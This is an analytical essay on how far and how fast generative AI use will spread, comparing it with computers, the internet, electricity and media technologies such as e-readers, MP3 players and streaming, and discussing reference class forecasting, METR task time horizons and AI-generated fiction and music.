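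Almost all of AI's lead over computers came from use outside work. In 1984, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job, and in 2024, 26.5 percent used generative AI for theirs. Outside work, the figures were 5 percent for computers and 34 percent for AI. Bick and colleagues attribute this largely to cost. A PC was expensive and the internet required a modem and a subscription, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. They conclude that equal adoption at work doesn't imply equal benefit, since people will use a free tool even if it is worth little to them.

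Computers and generative AI attracted similar people at first. Workers with degrees were about twice as likely as others to use either one, and workers under 50 were more likely to use them than older workers. But women led in computer use by six percentage points in 1984, because so many secretaries used computers, while men led in AI use by 7.5 points in 2024.

A quarter of the 2024 respondents said they had never heard of generative AI, so the survey counted them as non-users. Because these people had not decided against using it, use could still grow without any change in the product.

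### Where the clock starts

The comparison depends on the launch dates, which are matters of judgment. The economists say they chose them partly on the basis of ChatGPT's answers. They date computers from 1981, when the IBM PC, the first to sell more than a million, went on sale. Starting from the first big seller leaves out the slow years before it. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, had gone on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make computers four years older in 1984 and their adoption slower. The 1984 question also asked about any computer, which would include an office terminal connected to a mainframe, so the 1981 date leaves out earlier use of that kind too.

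Moving AI's starting date back has the opposite effect. If AI is dated from OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in mid-2020, it was a little over four years old at the time of the 2024 surveys. Its use at work would then have spread no faster than the computer's, which had reached about the same level in three years, though its use outside work would still have spread far faster. AI's reach of 62 percent in spring 2026 would have taken almost six years, close to the internet's seven. Epoch AI rejects earlier dates because language models before about 2020 were much less useful, though it notes that Google may already have been running the same kind of model inside its search engine for billions of people.

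Choosing a different year zero shifts the whole logistic curve along the time axis but does not change its ceiling, K. The date matters only to a forecaster who predicts AI's growth from an older technology's growth after the same age, and that method soon fails here. At three and a half years old, the internet had reached roughly 30 percent of Americans, and its reach later tripled. AI is already at 62 percent, so its reach cannot triple.

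Comparing technologies at the same level of adoption makes more sense. AI is now about where the internet was in 2002, and the internet took almost two more decades to go from 60 to 90 percent. If AI did the same, it would reach 90 percent of working-age adults in the mid-2040s. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that adoption can start quickly and slow down later.

### Household technologies since 1900

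Epoch AI's household data suggest that technologies now spread faster than they used to. On a fitted line, the time to reach 70 percent of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. The time to reach 10 percent did not fall.

Part of the decline in adoption times may be an artefact of Epoch AI's sample, which ends in 2005 and includes only technologies that had passed 70 percent adoption by then. A technology from 1900 had a century to reach that level, but one from 1985 had only twenty years, so the recent technologies in the sample are all fast ones. Adoption times would therefore appear to fall even if nothing had sped up, and they would fall most at the high thresholds, as they do in the fitted lines. Epoch AI had to drop the internet for this reason. It says its exclusions don't substantially change its conclusions, which is probably right about ChatGPT. The claim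 is harder to accept for the 17-year figure, because a technology launched in 2000 would have had only five years of data by 2005.

Electricity also shows how much the choice of start date can affect an adoption curve. Epoch AI says electricity took about four decades to go from zero to 70 percent of households. *Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy* (2025), from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, counts from Edison's first American power station in 1882 and reports only a third of households connected after about forty years.

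### Factories had electricity before they knew how to use it

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how factories gained from electricity in stages. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine, which drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. This required new buildings, so owners whose old ones were still serviceable waited.

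By the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations, electricity supplied only slightly more than half of the power that drove factory machinery. Productivity growth in manufacturing then jumped. David was trying to explain the economist Robert Solow's observation, quoted in IMF (2025), that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, makes the same argument about AI, that the technology is abundant but few firms are willing to abandon old workflows.

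Electric power was slow to reach factories, whereas AI reached offices almost at once, so David's history is a better guide to the reorganisation than to the wait before it. The waits may also be getting shorter. According to the IMF article, the productivity gains from computing came faster than those from steam and were larger.

General-purpose technologies do not always deliver decades of growth. The economist Paul Krugman accepts electrification as a good precedent but argues that the productivity boom driven by information technology in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early, deserves equal weight. People kept using computers after the boom ended, so intensive use of a technology does not guarantee a lasting economic payoff, just as wide reach does not guarantee intensive use.

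Adoption can also pause. The spread of home computers in the United States slowed in the late 1980s before surging in the 1990s, as The Economist pointed out in *Investors bet on AI boom* when business use of AI seemed to be levelling off.

Some countries may never use a technology intensively, even long after it arrives. Comin and Mestieri traced technologies across countries over two centuries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*. They found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner after rich ones than they did in the nineteenth century, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. A country can have a technology for generations and still use far less of it per person than its neighbours, so low use is sometimes the level at which a country levels off rather than an early stage.

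### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow this slow pattern in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. They divide the process into four stages. Invention produces better AI methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the change in organisations, laws and habits that lets people use it well. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and diffusion is the slowest.

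*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, illustrates the limits with two AI systems. AlphaZero learned to beat every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's developers had to test its self-driving cars on real roads, and after twenty years the cars still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow when the commentary appeared.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) respond to people who point to AI's rapid spread by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion." A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how long people use it and for what. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, were released, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. A majority of American doctors use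 AI, but only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

They also dismiss the popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The chart compares a free tool with social networks, which are of little use until friends join, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. In their view, it captures only curious early users, and growth slowed sharply afterwards.

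Two of these examples are weaker than they look. ChatGPT did grow slowly after its first months, but by August 2025, the month before the guide came out, it had 700 million weekly users. And use of thinking models jumped as soon as OpenAI's GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically, as the guide acknowledges. Having to choose from a menu had held those users back, and OpenAI removed that obstacle in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that automatic selection made the product better, which is the second of their stages. Still, the jump means that low use is not by itself a sign of slow-moving institutions.

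Other critics reject the comparison with electricity altogether. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. The blogger sees no reason why it shouldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. On this view the dynamo is a poor guide, because people had to redesign factories around it. If AI systems could plan and carry out the reorganisation themselves, the slowest of the four stages would speed up too.

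Narayanan and Kapoor concede some of this, writing in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs, and doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling AI transformative but still expected human and organisational change to set the pace.

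In the talk *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, technology scholar Vinsel (2026) calls adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". A few enthusiasts show what is possible, others try it, and most people wait until the usefulness is obvious. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the change AI brings could take a century and that society resists change more now than in earlier revolutions.

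### Reach and depth in the AI data

If generative AI follows the path of the computer, the internet and electricity, the share of people who use it will climb to a high ceiling fairly soon, while how much they use it will keep growing for decades. The data on the share of users fit this pattern so far. According to FRED, use among working-age Americans rose by 9.9 percentage points in both the year to the third quarter of 2025 and the year to the second quarter of 2026, with no sign of slowing. The timing is doubtful, though, because the internet gained its last thirty points most slowly, and the survey leaves out people over 64, who use chatbots least.

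AI use at work is still limited. According to Bick and colleagues, fewer than 3 percent of tasks have an AI adoption rate of at least 50 percent among the workers who do them. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 65 percent of American firms whose workers use AI reported using it for three or fewer tasks.

The share of work hours that generative AI assists is the most direct measure of depth of use, but the estimates are poor. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compared the 40 percent of American adults who used generative AI with the 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours it assisted. The February 2025 version of the Bick, Blandin and Deming paper gives a range of 1 to 5 percent, and the published version gives 1 to 7. All three ranges are for 2024, so revision alone has doubled the upper estimate, which makes a two-year trend hard to read. According to Poleg, who tracks the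 same survey's quarterly series, the share of workers using AI for work in a given week rose from about three in ten in late 2024 to nearly four in ten by the second quarter of 2026, while the shares of hours assisted and hours saved rose slowly. This pattern is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

The firms that spend most on AI don't fit this picture. Among Ramp's customers, the top 1 percent of AI buyers raised their spending per employee by more than a third between May and October 2026. Many of these firms, mostly backed by venture capital, presumably have few old workflows to replace. David found something similar in factories, where growing industries that were building new plants electrified well before those whose old buildings had not yet worn out.

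## Which features make a past technology a good comparison

Generative AI resembles electricity in some ways and the e-reader in others, so a forecaster can find a precedent for almost any estimate of where its use will level off. In Pew's surveys of American adults, e-book reading has never risen above 31 percent, MP3 player ownership peaked at 47 percent, and smartphone ownership had reached 91 percent by 2026. All three technologies are defensible comparisons for software that people use on a phone to read and write.

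Forty-nine percent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center. That already exceeds the two lower figures, so past media technologies can't supply a literal ceiling for generative AI as a whole. The two-point lead over MP3 players could be chance, however, and owning a device isn't the same as using an app. Past media technologies may still indicate how far particular uses of AI will spread.

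### The reference class problem

Choosing a comparison for AI raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and those classes have different records. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this affects everyone who uses probability as a guide, including people who treat it as a degree of belief and not as a frequency in past cases. He proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On that view, "the probability that AI use levels off below 60 percent" is incomplete until the forecaster adds a condition, such as "given that AI spreads like a media product". Adding the condition makes the assumption visible, but the forecaster still has to decide which condition to use.

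Statistics can help choose a comparison group when there are many cases to predict. An insurer, for example, can test which way of grouping customers best predicts their claims. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A University of Kent blog post describes Cheng's (2009) proposal to choose between reference classes in legal disputes as statisticians choose between models, with a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. This also needs many past outcomes, and there are few technologies like generative AI.

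Planners have turned the idea into a working method. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced overly optimistic forecasts to an "inside view", in which people reason from their own plans and neglect past statistics. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked about similar projects, its expert said that about 40 percent of the teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

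In Flyvbjerg's procedure, the forecaster picks a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in that distribution. Demand forecasts clearly need a method like this, because in Flyvbjerg's data new railways carried on average about half the passengers that planners had forecast.

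Reference class forecasting fits AI badly for several reasons. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes without precedent. It can also fail for familiar kinds of projects. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* examines a Danish public project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives even though its planners used the method, though that is only one project. The method also mainly corrects for optimism, but several forecasts of AI use, including those by British firms and EMARKETER, have been too low.

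People also use the term "outside view" more loosely than Flyvbjerg does. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, the entry *Inside Outside View* notes that the term may now cover more than reference class forecasting. Someone who predicts that AI will follow the same path as the e-reader is relying on one remembered case, which doesn't provide a distribution of outcomes.

### Six features

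Because there are so few cases, the best way to choose a comparison is to ask why the older curves leveled off where they did. Six features seem to help explain that, some much more than others.

An e-reader does one job, so it had little left to offer once phones and tablets did that job well enough. A technology with many uses gives each person several reasons to adopt it. In a survey that draws on a list of 2,040 detailed work activities, Bick and colleagues found that workers whose jobs include a task where AI use is common are more likely to use AI for their other tasks. Adoption at work also seems to lead to adoption outside it. How widely people spread their use is harder to measure. The top ten tasks account for 46 to 61 percent of use in chat logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but 22 percent in the survey. The researchers think the logs exaggerate the concentration, because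 the classifiers usually lack information about a user's occupation and group many kinds of work under headings such as editing.

A product that needs its own device reaches only the people who buy one, which is partly why MP3 players were so much rarer in poorer households. Streaming and chatbots run on phones that people already have. The cost of trying a product also affects its reach. Anyone can try a chatbot for free, so early reach is weak evidence of how much people value it. If use of a free product levels off, price is less likely to be the reason, and a price cut can't restart growth.

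The best guide to whether a new technology will level off at a partial share is probably whether people like what it replaces. Most e-book readers kept reading paper books, while few listeners missed the CD. For AI, this varies by task, since hardly anyone likes writing meeting minutes but many people care who wrote a novel or sang a song.

It matters whether a technology improved as it spread, because a better product can attract people who had no use for the old one. Griliches expected better hybrids to raise the ceiling on hybrid corn adoption for this reason. By contrast, the MP3 format barely changed after it caught on, and newer Kindles didn't change the books people read on them.

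It also matters who decides whether to use a technology. Readers chose e-readers, but publishers and authors choose print-on-demand, so its output could grow sharply without readers noticing. Employers can push AI use beyond what their staff would choose, which they did not do on a similar scale with e-readers. Ramp reports 99.5 percent AI adoption among its own employees.

The ratings below are judgments, and some cells could reasonably read differently.

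| | E-readers | Print-on-demand | MP3s | Streaming | Generative AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of functions | One | One | One | A few | Many |
| New device for the user | Yes | No | A player, until phones took over | No | No |
| Do people like what it replaces? | Yes, paper books | Readers see little difference | Mostly not | Mostly not | Depends on the task |
| Improvement while it spread | Small | Mostly in cost | Small | Moderate | Large |
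| Who chooses | Readers | Publishers and authors | Listeners | Listeners and viewers | Individuals, employers, producers and software makers |
| Cost to try | The price of a device | Low for authors | Nothing for copied files, more for a player | Nothing, with advertisements | Nothing |

Streaming is the closest of the four to generative AI, since it needs no new device, costs nothing to try and kept improving. But it has only a few functions, and its audience, not employers, decides whether to use it. Like AI, the computer has many functions and was adopted partly through employers, but it was an expensive new device. No past technology matches AI on all six features. Even if each feature were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the four media technologies cover at most four of them.

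Features that seem to explain where past technologies leveled off are easy to find once the outcomes are known. In Goodwin and colleagues' test, choosing the most similar older product worked no better than choosing one at random. The test didn't cover adoption ceilings, so features might still help predict them, but nobody has shown that they do. Features are more useful for finding comparisons for single uses of AI than for AI as a whole, because a question such as whether people like the alternative has one answer for a single use.

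### Fiction and music

AI-written fiction is the use of generative AI that most resembles e-books. It is most common in popular genres such as romance, according to The Week's *When bots write books*, and romance is also among the genres that moved furthest to e-books. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, novels with substantial AI text made up a smaller share of sales than of titles and earned about 11 percent of revenue, according to a summary of the research from MIT.

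Many of these books are weak, which also points to a partial share. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) reports that they get lower star ratings and that authors who had sold poorly before were much more likely to take up the tools. This difference in who uses the tools suggests that they are better than the average AI book indicates.

However, AI novels were still gaining ground in 2026. Novels with no AI text lost the most ground in genres where many titles are available on Kindle Unlimited, likely because subscribers pay nothing extra per book, so a mediocre one wastes only their time. If so, the ceiling for AI fiction depends partly on how readers pay, as the ceiling for e-books probably depended partly on price.

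The evidence from music is harder to interpret, because Deezer's own decisions help keep AI tracks at 1 to 3 percent of its streams. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations. It also plans to let users remove AI music from their searches. Forty-five percent of users want to filter it out, according to the Korean report 송 (2026), *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다*.

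Listeners' stated tastes don't match their playlists well. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Sixty-nine percent said fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods, and 60 percent of streaming users wanted to keep it out of the main charts. Seventy-four percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no such music, but 57 percent had some, according to Deezer's internal data. If both percentages described the same people, at least 31 percent would have AI music without knowing it. Deezer's users may differ from the survey's respondents, so the true overlap could be smaller.

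Listeners usually can't hear whether a song is AI-generated, whereas readers always know whether a book is on paper or on a screen. Objections to AI music can therefore limit its use only where someone labels it. Eighty percent of the respondents wanted labels, but where services don't provide them, AI music could spread well past the share that listeners say they would accept.

### Could other products absorb the chatbot?

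People stopped using MP3 players because their phones could play music, and standalone chatbots could decline for a similar reason. Search engines now provide AI-written answers, and word processors can draft text with AI. If these features are good enough, visits to chatbots could fall while use of generative AI rises, just as digital listening grew while people stopped buying music players.

So far ChatGPT looks more like the phone than the MP3 player. It has added image-making, search and coding, and its user numbers were growing quickly in the autumn of 2026. Narrower products, such as an app that only summarises documents, face a greater risk of being absorbed. But phones took years to displace MP3 players, so ChatGPT's growth in 2026 is weak evidence about its use in the 2030s.

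### Models that improve while they spread

Generative AI differs most from the media technologies in how much the product changes as people adopt it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the time skilled people need for tasks that a model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that models were still improving exponentially on work that software can check.

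The ceiling on use could rise as models handle longer tasks. For example, a firm might have 100 tasks a week, of which 60 take half an hour each, 30 take four hours and 10 take twenty hours, for a total of 350 hours. A model limited to tasks of up to an hour could help with 60 of the tasks but only 9 percent of the hours. With a limit of eight hours, it could help with 90 tasks and 43 percent of the hours, and with a limit of twenty hours, it could help with all of them. The firm counts as an adopter in all three cases, so a curve showing the share of firms that use AI would not capture this growth.

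METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to the time horizons themselves because it sees no sign of a slowdown yet, and because small differences in data from the left side of the curve can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". That sensitivity also makes early estimates of a ceiling unreliable in other cases.

Critics reply that these tasks are unlike most jobs, and METR accepts much of this. Its tasks are mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear criteria for success, and the people it times lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. Models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Still, METR rated some newer models "borderline above the bar" on that kind of work, up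 from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of AI time horizons, which come from tests, with the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

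The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The potential market is therefore growing, but probably more slowly than the chart suggests, since Naam's comparison concerns how fast the gains reach real work.

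AI may also be speeding up its own improvement, which no media technology did. METR studied this at Anthropic with access to internal information and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and describes much of what METR saw as open to several interpretations.

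Adoption can slow even as a technology improves. Streaming services added songs, podcasts and better recommendations, but the number of American accounts they gained each year still fell until 2024. Most of those improvements made listening more pleasant without giving people a new use for the service. Better AI models can do tasks that earlier ones failed at, which is a stronger reason to expect the ceiling on use to rise. But among people who already use AI every day, even that would increase how much they use it without adding users.

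### Use that surveys and user counts miss

When software companies build generative AI into products people already use, people can use it without choosing to or noticing. Print-on-demand is the nearest media precedent. Readers rarely know whether a paperback was printed on demand, so surveying them about it would not reliably measure its use. The Deezer figures show a similar gap between what people believe about their playlists and what is in them.

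This makes reach hard to define. If someone who reads the AI summary above a list of search results counts as a user, reach could soon include nearly everyone who searches the web, and the curve would provide little further information. If they don't count, surveys will miss people who rely on those summaries every day. The narrower definition is better for comparisons with e-readers or streaming accounts, because people chose those. Neither definition is much use for measuring the effect of AI on work, which is one reason to put more weight on intensity of use, as Ramp has done since mid-2026.

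Agents, which are software that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision, cause a different problem because people's time doesn't limit how many hours they can run. People have limited hours for music and television, and Nielsen's figures show that streaming grew on television almost entirely by taking time from cable and broadcast. In a company of 100 people, eight hours of chatbot use each would total 800 hours a day, about the most a working day allows. If each person kept three agents running around the clock, the total would be 7,200. According to METR, agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so each of those hours could contain more work than a person's.

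Automated use has already distorted one set of media figures: most streams of AI-generated tracks on Deezer came from fraudsters' software. A firm whose agents test code overnight does benefit from that use, but token counts don't distinguish useful runs from wasted ones, just as stream counts didn't distinguish listeners from bots.

Staff time and budgets still limit how much businesses use agents. Someone has to start the agents and check the results, and Stevens found that businesses' token use still falls at weekends. In May 2026, even the top 1 percent of Ramp's customers spent less than half a typical engineer's monthly salary per employee on AI, though that spending had grown 14.1 percent in a month. Lower prices would let firms buy more tokens on the same budget, but would do little for a firm whose staff have no time to review more work.

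### Trust, liability and law

Whether people use AI depends only partly on what it can do. Researchers have built "exposure scores" that predict which work AI is most likely to affect. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of modest technology skills or their employers' rules on privacy and compliance. Use is also low in personal services and in some work involving care or safety, where the researchers suggest that liability may discourage it. Workers with a lot of autonomy often use AI more than the scores predict.

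For a long time, barriers such as privacy rules could keep use well below what the models can do. But they differ from readers' attachment to paper because an employer can change a privacy rule in a day, and a supplier can offer a version of its model that complies with the rule.

Copyright could limit AI fiction. Among the top 50 selling books in the MIT summary, those with substantial AI text drew 45 percent of that text from rare expressions that appear in existing books. If courts treated that as infringement, shops might have to remove many of these books. Judging by the history of music, though, this might not reduce use much. After a court order closed Napster, its users moved to other file-sharing programs. The law strongly affected which services survived and who got paid, but had much less effect on whether people listened to digital music.

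### What would favour each side

A flat curve would be much better evidence for the media pattern if it stayed flat while models improved and prices fell. People who don't use AI because it is too weak or too expensive should respond to those changes, but people who prefer to work without it won't. The measure would have to cover every generative AI product, so that people who switched from a chatbot to an AI search engine weren't counted as having quit. To measure intensity, it would help to follow a fixed group of firms, such as those that adopted AI in 2024. If they stopped adding tasks and tokens per employee over several years of falling prices, their intensity of use would have a ceiling separate from the one on adoption.

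Evidence that the ceiling on AI use is rising would come from areas where use is now low, such as clerical work, much of which models can already help with. Use there could rise after firms get more capable models or versions that meet their privacy rules. Another sign would be tasks in which more than 70 percent of workers use AI, since Bick and colleagues found none. For agents, a lasting rise in the share of their tokens that businesses use at weekends would mean that use was becoming less tied to office hours.

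Evidence from fiction and music should come sooner. AI novels would be following the e-book if their share of sales in the first three months after publication stopped rising while their share of new titles kept growing. Deezer's planned switch will test whether people act on the objections they express in surveys. If listeners leave it off and keep playing tracks labelled as AI-generated, that would be evidence that the objections are weaker than the survey answers suggest.
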